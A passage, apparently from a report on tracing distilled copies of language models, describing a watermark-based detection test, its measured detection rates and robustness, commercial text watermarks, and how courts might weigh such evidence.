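2. Briefly train a small model on unmarked answers from the target. For each collection, calculate how this model's weights would have to change to make those answers more likely.
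3. Remove the directions of change that ordinary, unmarked models have in common.
4. Rank the keys by the cosine between their direction and the suspect's.

If *m* decoys score at least as high as the real key, the *p*-value is (1 + *m*)/1,000. With an unrelated model, the real key would rank first only once in 1,000 tests. This holds only if the owner chose the key beforehand, because an accuser who could choose among 1,000 keys afterwards could always pick one that ranked first.

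Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 copies across 24 architectures on watermarked mathematical reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their test identified 79% of the copies when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An earlier test identified 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the missed copies had not learned the task well.

Detection depended on the marked text making up much of the training data. With a three-token watermark and a 1% false positive rate, the test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training text was marked, and caught over 90% of copies once the share reached 75%. It caught 83% of copies when the prompts came from the same mathematics collection as the training text, but only 4% with programming prompts. A commercial developer that mixes distilled answers into a much larger dataset could easily go undetected.

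Pruning a tenth of a copy's weights or storing them at 8-bit precision hardly affected detection, and copies remained detectable after reinforcement learning. Further fine-tuning on unmarked text weakened the signal substantially. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) extends marking to copies trained only on a model's scores, which is relevant when attackers use the target as a grader. Its mark also remained detectable after further training, though deliberate removal weakened it more.

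Commercial models are starting to carry such marks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID to comply with the EU's AI Act. Chang and colleagues tested SynthID with a three-token watermark on 50 copies and detected it in 78%, with 0.1% false positives. Anthropic describes its watermark as a way to recognise text that Claude helped write and doesn't mention copied models. It also says that code contains less of the watermark, because there is often only one correct way to continue. Several of the alleged distillation campaigns targeted programming ability, so any copies they produced may be among the hardest to trace.

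Even a clear detection doesn't show how a developer got the text. The developer could have queried the target against the rules, bought transcripts, or collected marked text that other people had published. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) adds that a mark in a text could be a deliberate forgery, and advises courts to treat watermark evidence with serious scepticism until its error rates are stable.

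### Contracts and courts

These tests seem to have played little part in legal disputes so far. When Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had broken its terms of service, it based its allegation on account data.

A Chinese court has ruled on a copied model using more direct evidence. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* reports on a dispute between Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and Yiruike, the company behind the B612 camera app. Both offered an effect that turns people into animated characters. In March 2025 the court found that the two models' architectures and convolutional-layer data were highly similar, and that Yiruike had offered no evidence of substantial differences. It upheld a ruling of unfair competition but did not accept that copyright protected the model. Such a comparison would help little with a copy trained on the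 target's answers, because the copy's weights may look nothing like the target's.

Proving that a model is a copy doesn't prove that it infringes anything. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation can be theft if copyright doesn't protect an AI model's output. A provider may therefore have a stronger claim under its contract, but it would still have to link the suspect model's developer to the accounts that collected the answers.

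US courts would probably apply the Daubert criteria for scientific evidence to an expert's testimony about a watermark or fingerprint. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) lists these criteria as testability, a known error rate, peer review and general acceptance. The error rate is likely to cause the most trouble, because it depends on which independent models the expert uses for comparison. In the fingerprint example, an expert who assumed a match rate of 10% when comparable models matched 25% of the time would understate the chance of a false accusation by a factor of about six million.
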